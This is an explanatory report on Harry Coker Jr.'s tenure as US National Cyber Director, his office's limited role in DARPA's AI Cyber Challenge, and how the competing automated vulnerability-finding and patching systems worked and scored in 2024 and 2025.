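# Harry Coker Jr. on AI for cyber defense and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

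## Coker, his office and the start of the AI Cyber Challenge

Harry Coker Jr. is a retired American naval officer and intelligence official who served as US National Cyber Director, the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, from December 2023 to January 2025. He headed the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a small White House office that Congress created in 2021. His tenure is associated with the idea that artificial intelligence can shift the advantage in cyberspace toward defenders, because it can find and fix many software flaws quickly. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help, was a public test of that idea. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started the competition in 2023, before Coker took office, and ran it until 2025.

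### Coker's career

Coker graduated from the Naval Academy and served as a Navy officer for 20 years before joining the CIA in 2000, according to GovernmentCIO Media's *Senate Confirms New White House Cyber Director*. His official biography, the White House's *About the Director*, lists leadership posts in the CIA's science and digital directorates and as head of its Open Source Enterprise, where "open source" means publicly available information, not open-source software. From 2017 to 2019 he was executive director of the National Security Agency (NSA), its third in command. He then moved to the private sector, where he held posts including one at C5 Capital, a London firm that funds cybersecurity, energy security and space businesses.

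President Biden nominated Coker as national cyber director in July 2023. The Senate confirmed him 59 to 40 on December 12, according to Military Times' *Senate confirms Navy, NSA veteran Coker as national cyber director* (2023). The encyclopedia entry *United States National Cyber Director* lists his term as December 15, 2023 to January 20, 2025, the day the Biden administration ended.

Chris Inglis, the office's first director, resigned early in 2023, and two acting directors, Kemba Walden and Drenan Dudley, led it for the ten months before Coker took over. The office had around 90 staff in May 2024, according to The Record's *Cyber director sees potential for a new era in White House office* (2024).

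### What the office can do

ONCD's powers limit how much credit or blame its director can take for a research competition. Under the U.S. Code's section *National Cyber Director*, the director advises the president on cybersecurity policy and leads the coordination of national cyber strategy across the government. He reviews other agencies' yearly budget proposals and tells their heads whether the proposals fit the strategy. He also reports to Congress each year on cyber threats, including those from new technology. The listed duties do not include running research, and the section does not change the authority of any other agency head. A director who thinks DARPA should spend more on automated patching can recommend it and take the matter to the president, but cannot order it.

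The Lawfare legal commentary *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* likewise describes the director's long list of duties as the ordinary advising and coordinating work of a presidential aide. Two early advocates of the office, writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that it had "not performed up to expectations", especially in making federal cyber policy coherent (FDD, 2025). They attributed this to the difficulty of the job and to disputes over authority inside the Executive Office of the President.

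The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024), which came out five months into Coker's term, divides the work into 100 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a deadline. ONCD tracks progress on all of them and leads some itself, including one to make open-source software more secure. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, a different White House body, is responsible for updating the federal cybersecurity research strategy. None of the 100 initiatives has AIxCC in its title.

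### Flaws, patches and the attacker's edge

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to steal data or take control of a machine. Programmers fix it with a patch, which is a change to the code. A patch protects users only once they install it, so a vulnerability can stay dangerous long after programmers have written the patch.

Attackers are usually thought to have the easier job. If a program contains forty usable flaws and its programmers fix thirty-eight, an attacker who finds either of the remaining two can still get in. ONCD's *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024) listed "longstanding structural asymmetries" that favor attackers, including that they can start exploiting a vulnerability before defenders have developed and deployed a patch. Connections between networks also help attackers, since one break-in can lead to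 many victims. So does the continued use of programming languages that lack memory safety, a property that rules out a large class of vulnerabilities.

This is an argument about the structure of the contest, and nobody in these accounts quantified the edge. Some observers even said the other side had it. Axios reported in *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI cybersecurity tools* (2023), its article on the AIxCC launch, that officials hoped to strengthen the "slight edge defenders have right now", but did not say what the edge consisted of.

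A machine that finds software flaws would appeal to defenders in particular because they can run it on their own code before release. Attackers can use such a machine too, but they can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. If the machine also writes the patches, flaws can be fixed sooner after they are found, though this depends on how good the patches are and who installs them.

Much of the code in question is open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. DARPA (2023), citing the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, said it appears in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of programs that together run a phone, a car or an electrical grid. According to Government Executive's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024), a 2024 study by the software company Synopsys found open-source components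 in more than 96% of over 1,000 commercial codebases. It also found that 84% contained at least one known vulnerability, a flaw that somebody had already found and reported.

The people who maintain this code are often unpaid. In *National Cyber Director Coker Opening Remarks at DEF CON* (2024), Coker spoke of vital packages kept going by "tiny bands of volunteers". The White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024) cites evidence from the company Tidelift that more than half of open-source maintainers call themselves "unpaid hobbyists". It also reports a warning from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used projects, that money for identifying vulnerabilities has to come with money for fixing them. Volunteers who receive accurate bug reports but no help have more work, and their software is not much safer.

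The same summary cites two cases in which a security problem in one project threatened a great many users. Log4Shell, in 2021, was a vulnerability in a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs. The XZ Utils backdoor, in 2024, was a hidden means of access that someone had planted in a common compression tool.

### The launch

The Biden administration announced AIxCC on August 9, 2023, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Teams had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities on its own, and use it on the kind of code that runs the internet and critical infrastructure such as power and transport.

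Perri Adams, a program manager at DARPA, conceived and designed the competition. On a press call reported by MeriTalk, a government technology publication, she said defenders faced "a daunting maze of technology" without tools that could secure it at scale. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, compared AIxCC to the DARPA Grand Challenge, an earlier contest for driverless vehicles that he credited with starting the self-driving car field. Like the Grand Challenge, AIxCC offered prizes, which can draw in people who would never bid for a defense contract. McHenry hoped that a lasting community of builders would form around the problem.

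Up to seven small businesses could win DARPA funding to compete through a federal small-business research program, and anyone else eligible could register and compete without DARPA money. DARPA planned for up to twenty teams to reach a semifinal in August 2024 at DEF CON, the large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The top teams, five at most, would then have a year to improve their systems before a final at DEF CON 2025. DARPA ultimately advanced seven teams to the final.

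Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give competitors access to their AI models and expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project that works to secure open-source code, joined as an adviser. In the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023), OpenSSF described its task as guiding teams toward problems that matter in practice, such as software supply chain security. The White House also gave it the job of helping to get the winning code into use.

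The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research for the federal government, joined AIxCC after the challenge had begun, though accounts often describe it as a founding partner. DARPA (2024) announced the partnership on March 21, 2024, after a run of cyberattacks on American health care. ARPA-H committed $20 million to reward top performers and help move the resulting tools into hospitals, medical devices and biotech equipment.

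### ONCD's part in it

When DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge on August 9, 2023, Coker was a nominee waiting for a Senate vote. He took office as director four months later. By then DARPA had settled the basic design, the four AI companies involved and the first prize fund. ARPA-H joined the challenge and the 2024 semifinal took place during his term, which ended almost seven months before the final.

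His office does not appear in the launch record either. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), names DARPA as leader, along with the four companies and OpenSSF, but not ONCD. The officials who spoke for the White House came from other offices. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined the press call. IAPP's *US launches AI Cyber Challenge to secure critical digital infrastructures* (2023) quotes Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology.

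ONCD's press release of August 9, the day AIxCC was announced, is in the White House archive of the office's announcements. It concerns cybersecurity jobs and a recruiting tour that Walden, then acting director, was starting in Las Vegas that day. The next day, ONCD took up a subject much closer to AIxCC, asking the public how the government should make open-source software safer in the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Requests Public Comment on Open-Source Software* (2023). DARPA was one of ONCD's four partners in the request, but the notice does not mention the competition.

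The link between ONCD and AIxCC is better documented in that consultation. ONCD had convened an interagency group on open-source security since 2022, with DARPA among its members. The group's summary of the replies, published in August 2024, listed AIxCC among relevant federal activities and credited the competition to DARPA and ARPA-H. ONCD may well have given advice in private before the launch, since most of its work is advisory. The public documents show only that it later included a DARPA program in its own account of federal work on open-source software.

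### The prize money and the open-source rule

Published totals for the prizes differ, mostly because they date from different times and count different things. At the launch DARPA offered $18.5 million, which the White House rounded to "almost $20 million". By August 2024 the official figure was $29.5 million. DARPA's program page, *AI Cyber Challenge*, includes in the larger total $7 million for small businesses, which was separate from the prize fund at the launch. The rest of the increase matches the $2 million for each of the two extra finalists. DARPA (2025) gave the prize money for the final as $8.5 million, including $4 million for first place, and with that figure both totals add up exactly.

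| Part of the fund | August 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | up to 7 × $1 million, counted separately | 7 × $1 million |
| Teams reaching the final | up to 5 × $2 million | 7 × $2 million |
| Prizes in the final | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Published total | $18.5 million | $29.5 million |

ARPA-H's $20 million commitment covered both prizes and getting the tools into use, so adding it on top would be a mistake.

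Adams told reporters at the launch that DARPA would ask prize winners to make their systems widely available for free. By the time DARPA named the seven finalists a year later, the request had become a rule. To accept a prize and compete in the final, a team had to agree to publish its cyber reasoning system afterwards under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source (DARPA, 2024). The rule suited a competition about open-source code, because a volunteer project with no budget could run the same tool as a bank. Attackers could run it too, as with any published security tool.

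Teams had released four of the seven systems by the time DARPA announced the results in August 2025. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated the technology into software relevant to real critical infrastructure.

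## What Coker and his office said about AI and cyber defense

Coker said that AI could help with cybersecurity and that it also brought risks. He did not make the stronger claim that AI favors defenders, whether in his Senate testimony, in his speeches at the McCrary Institute, DEF CON and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), or in the essay he published two days before leaving office. Alexei Bulazel, a White House official in the next administration, did make that claim in August 2025.

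### Coker's own words

Coker gave his most detailed known answer about AI before he took office, at his confirmation hearing on November 2, 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the White House's March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy barely mentioned AI, and asked what Coker would focus on. In the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Harry Coker, Jr., Jeff Rezmovic, and Suzanne E. Summerlin* (2024), Coker replies that AI, like many emerging technologies, has pros and cons. He described one benefit, data analysis, saying that cybersecurity depends on so much data that analysts need AI to turn it into "actionable intelligence in a timely manner".

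DARPA was testing a different use of AI. A system that reads network records can detect an attack under way, for example by flagging one login from an unlikely place among millions of ordinary ones. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) looked for flaws in code before anyone attacked it. Coker didn't mention finding or fixing flaws in his answer, or the challenge, which was then three months old.

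He also said that AI's risks needed attention along with its benefits. He admitted that he had not finished reading President Biden's new executive order on AI, which ran to more than 100 pages. When Blumenthal asked what the order would require of him, Coker pointed to ONCD's seat on the White House AI Council. Nextgov's *Cyber Director nominee talks AI, collaboration at confirmation hearing* (2023) described him as excited about AI's potential to ease the workload of security staff, but the transcript does not support that level of enthusiasm.

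AI was a minor subject in his speeches as director. After his first major address in Washington, to the Information Technology Industry Council on February 7, 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported his warning that hackers linked to China were trying to get into critical infrastructure, and MeriTalk's *Coker Teases Coming Progress Report on NCS Implementation* covered his plans for carrying out the national strategy.

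On May 22, Coker spoke at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity research center. He mentioned AI once, as the last of five trends that ONCD had examined in its report on the country's cybersecurity (Coker, 2024, *National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at the McCrary Institute at Auburn University*). The next day he gave the keynote to the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the president. He said his office was trying to solve three difficult problems: protecting space systems, securing internet routing and building a larger workforce. The official summary, NSTAC's *Member Meeting Open Session* (2024), includes no remarks from him on AI.

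On August 3, 2024, Coker gave the keynote at BDPACON24, a technology conference in Atlanta. Its theme was data analysis "Forged by the Power of AI", according to bdpatoday's *The Honorable Harry Coker, Jr. @ BDPACON24* (2024). Coker may well have talked about AI that evening, but the organizers chose the theme, so it is not evidence that he thought AI would help defenders more than attackers.

One week later he was at DEF CON in Las Vegas, where DARPA was holding the AIxCC semifinal. The prepared text of his speech (White House, 2024) mentions neither AI nor the competition. In it he praised security researchers and discussed open-source software, programming languages and internet routing. He then had an unscripted conversation with his host. The topics he announced for it were memory safety, routing, firmware (the software built into devices) and open-source software. He may have mentioned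 AIxCC then or elsewhere at the conference. Still, if he had seen the competition as central to his office's work, a speech to thousands of hackers during the semifinal would have been a natural place to mention it.

At the CyberTalks conference on October 30, Coker spoke about agencies too burdened by cyberattacks and complex problems to innovate, according to *Coker* (Starks, 2024), an article on the news site CyberScoop. He again used routing security as his example of a problem that ONCD could take on for them.

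Coker's farewell speech on January 7, 2025, mentions AI once. In the White House (2025) text, he calls for partnerships to solve more of the hardest problems, "like the challenges posed by AI and quantum computing". He used almost the same words when he delivered the speech, according to the transcript in FDD's *Cyber Strategies and Successes* (2024), and AI did not come up in the questions afterwards.

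One of his answers comes close to describing an imbalance between attack and defense. Asked about state and local governments, he said that defense had to scale up as offense had. He proposed doing this through shared services, and in his speech he had already recommended one, a free federal service that screens the internet addresses a school's computers look up. Eleven days later, in *Our Nation's Enduring Cyber Mission*, Coker (2025) again called for "scalable cybersecurity solutions" for communities with many weaknesses and little money. In the same essay he listed AI among innovations that bring both "opportunities and threats", without saying which he expected to be larger.

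In The Record's *Coker* interview, given after he left office, he said his biggest wins included cooperation between agencies, dropping unnecessary degree requirements for cyber jobs, and routing security. He did not list AI among his biggest wins or among the things he would have done with more time.

Coker gave many other talks, and a remark in one of them may be why he is associated with the pro-defender view. No titles in the White House archive of his speeches from September 2024 to January 2025, or in the White House list for the first five months of 2024, mention AI. This is only weak evidence that he didn't discuss it, since most of the titles give only the place where he spoke. The documents support attributing to Coker himself only the views that AI "can and must" help defenders process data and that its risks deserve equal attention.

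### Preventing flaws before anyone has to find them

Coker believed strongly that programmers should create fewer software flaws. In his farewell speech he compared cybersecurity to fire safety. A city needs firefighters, but it also needs building codes, which make fires rarer and less destructive. He thought governments had spent too long reacting to incidents, and that "reacting" would never be enough.

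His main example was memory safety. Suppose a programmer reserves memory for a 50-character name and forgets to check the length. In an older language such as C, someone can then enter 500 characters, and the extra ones overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. If that is the program's record of which instruction to run next, an attacker can choose the extra characters so that the program runs the attacker's own code. A memory-safe language checks the length automatically, so the same mistake usually causes an error message or a crash, and the attacker gains no control.

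ONCD set out this case in February 2024, two months after Coker arrived, in a report called *Back to the Building Blocks*. In his farewell speech, Coker said the office had asked technology manufacturers to prevent "entire classes of vulnerabilities" by adopting memory-safe languages. It also asked researchers for better ways to measure software quality. Coker told the DEF CON audience that he had been surprised that a White House office produced such a technical paper, and that the research behind it had convinced him. He was also pleased that the White House's endorsement of formal methods had become "a bit of a meme". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as its specification requires. Such a proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody tried in testing.

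Prevention is attractive because a change of programming language removes a whole category of flaws from everything programmers write afterwards. A patch removes only one flaw from one program, and the same programmers may introduce another next month. A change of language also helps with the problem of counting flaws, since finding thirty-eight with an AI system does not show whether the program had forty or four hundred. That uncertainty is one reason better measurement matters both to preventing flaws and to finding them.

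But prevention does little for software that already exists. Coker acknowledged at DEF CON that memory-safe languages had been available for years and that critical software was still written in C because C was convenient. Rewriting that code is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. Until it is rewritten, its owners need to find and patch its flaws, and DARPA designed AIxCC to automate that work. Memory safety also doesn't stop every serious flaw. Log4Shell was in a component written in Java, which is memory-safe, and the XZ Utils backdoor was not a programming mistake.

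Better languages reduce the number of new flaws, and AI tools can work through the old ones. Coker does not seem to have connected the two remedies in public, though he came close in his farewell speech. He said that DARPA had recently announced an investment of roughly a quarter of a billion dollars in technical work "aligned with" *Back to the Building Blocks*, and he presented that work as a sign of his office's influence. He did not name the program. The sum is more than eight times the $29.5 million that DARPA gave as its total for AIxCC.

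Coker also doubted that technical solutions were enough. In the farewell speech, he distinguished problems that nobody has solved from problems where a solution exists but too many people have to adopt it, or where their interests conflict. His favorite example of slow adoption was internet routing. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and for decades a network could announce a false route and draw in traffic meant for another. A registration system lets other networks reject false routes, but address owners had little incentive to sign up. Coker said a campaign led by ONCD had raised the share of federal civilian address space able to use the system, or covered by an agreement that would allow it, from a quarter to roughly 90% in a year.

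AI-written patches could have the same problem, since users still have to install them. Coker wanted to address such problems by changing incentives. At his confirmation hearing, he said companies should aim to be "secure to market" as well as first to market. As director, he had his office prepare options for making software makers legally liable for insecure products. Liability would give companies a reason to use AI tools on their code before release, though he did not make this argument.

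### What his office published

ONCD wrote somewhat more about AI than Coker said aloud. In its May 2024 report on the country's cybersecurity posture, which Coker signed, the office described AI as presenting both opportunities and challenges. It described no upside to the other four trends in the report, which were risks to critical infrastructure, ransomware, attacks through suppliers and commercial spyware. ONCD did not say in the report that AI's opportunities would outweigh its challenges.

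The document closest to AIxCC is the summary of the 107 replies to the open-source consultation, published on August 9, 2024, the day before Coker's DEF CON speech. The recommendations include research into using AI to make software more secure, with a warning that AI tools can give imprecise results. This is a serious drawback for volunteer maintainers, because if a tool reports ten flaws and only two are real, someone has to investigate the other eight for nothing. The organizers of AIxCC addressed this problem with the proof of vulnerability, an input that shows a flaw exists by triggering it.

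The government listed its own planned actions in the summary, and Coker presented some of them on stage. He announced at DEF CON, during the semifinal, that the Department of Homeland Security was putting more than $11 million into open-source security. Part of that money would fund a new Open Source Software Prevalence Initiative, which would work with the national laboratories to find out how common open-source software is in the systems that control equipment such as pumps and power lines.

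Patches depend on this kind of information because an operator who doesn't know that a component is in a control system will not know to update it. Coker had raised the same problem at the McCrary Institute, where he described a federal review of Log4Shell. The reviewers found that the government had no central inventory of the open-source software it used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, was studying whether to set up a center to keep one.

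ONCD's documented support for AIxCC amounted to little more than listing the competition among federal work on open-source software. Coker had one stronger way to support it, because his office helped the White House budget office set agencies' cybersecurity priorities. At FDD he said he wanted this guidance to become "budget direction". Nothing he said suggests that he used the guidance to support AIxCC. In the interview with The Record, he called ONCD "a strategy and policy shop" with no direct link to operational results, and said it had struggled to measure its own effectiveness.

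### Other officials, before and after

Two of Coker's colleagues were much more outspoken at the same DEF CON. CISA director Jen Easterly and Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, both gave what Mitchell (2024, *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*) called "enthusiastic endorsements" of AI for finding vulnerabilities. Easterly added that the government had to address the risks AI posed to critical infrastructure. Earlier that week, at the neighboring Black Hat conference, Lisa Einstein of CISA and Kathleen Fisher of DARPA discussed what AI could do for security. The presentations also covered the danger of a "rush to market" with AI products that nobody had properly checked for weaknesses (Mitchell, 2024, *CISA, DARPA officials see cyber advantages among the risks*).

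These officials were talking about finding flaws, which Coker had not mentioned when he discussed AI. Being good at finding flaws doesn't necessarily mean that AI favors defenders, since it could be even more useful to attackers.

Bulazel, the senior director for cyber on President Trump's National Security Council, took that further step a year later, at DEF CON in August 2025. Nextgov's *In pitch to hacker community, Trump’s NSC cyber lead says AI key* (2025) quotes him as believing "very strongly" that AI would be "more advantageous for defenders than offense". His reason was that, with the right model, a developer could find the vulnerabilities in a router's source code and generate patches without "an elite team of government-trained hackers".

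Attackers can also use AI to get by with fewer elite hackers, and Bulazel accepted that it could help them write malicious software. His argument is stronger for the router's manufacturer than for defenders in general, because the manufacturer can issue an official patch and has the source code, which an attacker may lack. With open-source software, both sides can read the code, so the defender's only remaining advantage is being able to issue the official patch.

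AIxCC also briefly entered federal policy at the end of Coker's term. Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed on January 16, 2025, directed the Department of Energy to launch a pilot program on using AI to defend energy infrastructure. The department had to start the pilot within 180 days of the end of AIxCC, working with DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and could include automated vulnerability detection and patch management. This was a presidential order, not a statement by Coker, but it gave the competition's research a direct route into use. President Trump removed the pilot in Executive Order 14306 on June 6, 2025, though he kept the statement that AI could transform cyber defense by identifying vulnerabilities quickly. The AIxCC final, which would have started the 180-day period, was still two months away.

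## What the competition measured in 2024 and 2025

Bulazel's argument depends on machines that can find flaws and write patches that work, and AIxCC measured how well they did both. In the August 2024 semifinal, the competing systems found 37% and patched 25% of the synthetic vulnerabilities, which are flaws the organizers put into real code to score the systems. In the final a year later, they found 86% and patched 68%. These rates combine the results of all the teams, so any single system did worse.

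### How a cyber reasoning system works

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, built Buttercup, which relies mainly on fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it fail. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) describes how the system first takes in source code in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source projects. The code comes with harnesses, small programs that each feed inputs to one part of the software, such as the part that reads image files. Buttercup then compiles the software with sanitizers, checks that stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as writing outside the memory reserved for an input.

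Buttercup then starts fuzzing. Random changes to an input work badly when a program accepts only a certain format, such as a well-formed web address. Buttercup therefore has a language model write short Python programs that generate inputs in the right format, and the fuzzer alters those inputs.

When an input crashes the program or sets off a sanitizer, Buttercup saves it as a proof of vulnerability. Hundreds of inputs can trigger the same flaw, so Buttercup removes duplicates before trying to write a patch. Four AI agents, language models that can use tools and work in several steps, share that job. One looks for the cause, one chooses a strategy, one writes the code and one studies failed attempts. Buttercup rebuilds the program with the patch and runs the proof again to check that the crash is gone. It also runs the project's tests, because a patch that deleted the feature would stop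 the crash too. If a patch fails, the agents try again.

Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, relied mainly on language models. According to Theori (2025), its system, RoboDuck, starts by having language models read the code for mistakes, in single functions or larger blocks. A traditional analysis tool called Infer also searches C code, but about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms by Theori's criteria.

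RoboDuck can collect tens of thousands of suspected flaws, so it filters them twice. A language model rates how likely each report is to be real, for about $0.001, and an agent investigates the top 20%, for about $0.50 each. Filtering 10,000 reports this way costs about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating them all, and a budget cap on each task could reduce the cost further. Another agent then tries to write an input that triggers the flaw, while a patching agent works on a fix without waiting for that proof. Fuzzing is a backup. It also uses the inputs the agents have tried, and Theori saw it sometimes crash the program before the agent could.

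Five of the seven finalists used language models to write triggering inputs directly, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and the official competition data. Theori had thought it was the only team to do so. Members of three competing teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the competition, were among the study's authors. Most finalists mixed the two approaches. The winning system, which its builders describe in *ATLANTIS* (2025), also used symbolic execution, a method that treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that reaches a chosen line of code.

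Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the final's flaws ordinary fuzzing could have found. They ran a fuzzer with no language model on every harness that led to a flaw, in three runs of up to six hours each. It triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. The Java flaws tended to need more elaborate inputs, and many made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

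The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. Reaching some of them required compressed data or text in a strict pattern, which random changes almost never get right but a language model can work out from the code. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had a big hint because it was asked to check one specific change to the code. The researchers acknowledge that a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more. Still, their result suggests language models added a good deal to fuzzing, mostly where the search was narrow or the input was complicated.

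### The 2024 semifinal

DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on the same tasks, based on five open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika. The organizers inserted the flaws into copies of the projects, so ordinary users never received them (Diecks, 2024, *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential*).

The systems found 22 of 59 synthetic flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). Eleven of the 15 unique patches were for C code and four were for Java. Patches took two hours on average, according to DARPA's program manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Theori says in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that it came first among the seven finalists.

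One discovery was a real flaw in SQLite3 that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, had the system that found and patched it. DARPA said SQLite's developers had received a report of the bug.

The semifinal rules probably made the systems look worse at patching than they were. A team could get credit for a patch only if its own system had proved the flaw, which penalized systems that were good at fixing flaws but bad at finding them. For the final, the organizers dropped that requirement and tested patches against the proofs from all the teams. They also chose new projects and gave each team its own budget, and the teams had another year of work and newer AI models. The rise from 37% to 86% reflects all these changes.

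### The 2025 final

The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in a project. In the other 32, the system had to check a particular change to the code. The largest project, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million lines.

Team Atlanta won, followed by Trail of Bits and Theori. In total, the seven systems found 54 synthetic flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average patch took 45 minutes.

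They also found 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. Six flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion about C, but the result is a reason for caution because DARPA had reported similar success in the two languages on synthetic flaws. Zhang and colleagues later reported higher totals, with 25 real flaws found across ten projects and 12 patched. They didn't explain the difference, though the process of reporting flaws to maintainers continued after DARPA announced its figures.

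There are two sets of published success rates because DARPA changed the total number of flaws. On the day of the results, Carney's slides listed 54 of 70 flaws as found and 43 as patched, or 77% and 61%. News reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* used those rates. DARPA later added a note to its announcement saying that the competition's administrator had reviewed the total and found 63 synthetic flaws. The smaller total raised the rates to 86% and 68%.

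Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues, who also use 63, explained why the count fell by seven flaws. Carney's slides listed 53 tasks from 28 projects, but Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, because the organizers excluded five tasks that had no harness. Those five tasks may have contained the seven missing flaws, but no published source confirms this.

DARPA's corrected announcement still misleadingly says that the systems patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all 63 flaws but 80% of the 54 they identified. In the semifinal, they patched 15 of the 22 flaws they identified, or 68%. The systems improved much more at finding flaws than at patching the ones they had found.

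A single downloaded system is unlikely to match the pooled rates. Trail of Bits (2025) reported finding 28 flaws and patching 19. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed team found 28, including six real ones, and patched 14. Even Team Atlanta had only 43 correct proofs, some of them for real flaws, so it proved at most 68% of the synthetic flaws.

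### What a patch cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison overstates the AI systems' cost advantage because $152 is the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a "bundle" that matched these to the same flaw. If five teams each proved, patched and bundled the same flaw, that counted as 15 successes, though only one flaw was fixed.

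The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. They patched 43 distinct synthetic flaws, so total spending averaged about $8,300 per patched flaw.

Even the $152 figure is hard to reproduce. It implies about 2,360 successes. The submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' study give only about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, which would put the cost at more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, and one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

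For a software project that wants to run one of the systems, the most useful figure is probably what each team spent per correct patch. Theori spent about $1,600, Trail of Bits $2,100 and Team Atlanta $3,300, including money spent on flaws they failed to fix. These figures exclude the time a person would need to check the patches and the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had received $2 million.

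### What decided the ranking

A patch earned up to six points, a proof up to two, and a verdict on another tool's warning up to one. A bundle could add or subtract seven points. Points for everything except bundles fell over time, reaching half their starting value at the deadline.

The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures. The number of correct patches follows from their accuracy rates, and the patch counts leave out duplicates.

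| Team | Final score | Correct patches | Points lost for inaccuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
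| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but largely stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because Wireshark's 47 compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for proofs than any team except Team Atlanta, then lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted them.

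Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta discovered that its system would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to protect the harnesses. In the test round, the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project, so the rule could have blocked every patch. The team fixed it in time. It had also divided its system into several independent ones, so that a failure in one would not stop the others.

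Accuracy decided second place. The organizers multiplied a team's points on each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% of its points if half were, and 13% if 40% were. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before this adjustment and finished 8.7 points behind after it. Because of the adjustment and both teams' outages, the result is weak evidence about whether fuzzing or language models make the better foundation.

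Theori submitted 43 wrong patches along with its 20 correct ones and lost about 7% of its points. A volunteer maintainer who had to read all 63 would probably consider that penalty lenient.

### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

A system can check automatically that a patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the proof and passes the project's tests. Team Atlanta calls a patch that passes these checks only "likely correct", because a patch can stop a crash without fixing the flaw. In Java, for example, a programmer can wrap the whole program in code that catches every error and carries on.

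Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of checking fails. They gave the proofs for all 63 flaws to two AI patching tools, the general coding agent Claude Code and a simpler agent from Team Atlanta's system. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two experts reviewed those patches and rejected 20 (38%). The experts also rejected 26 of the simpler agent's 57 passing patches (46%).

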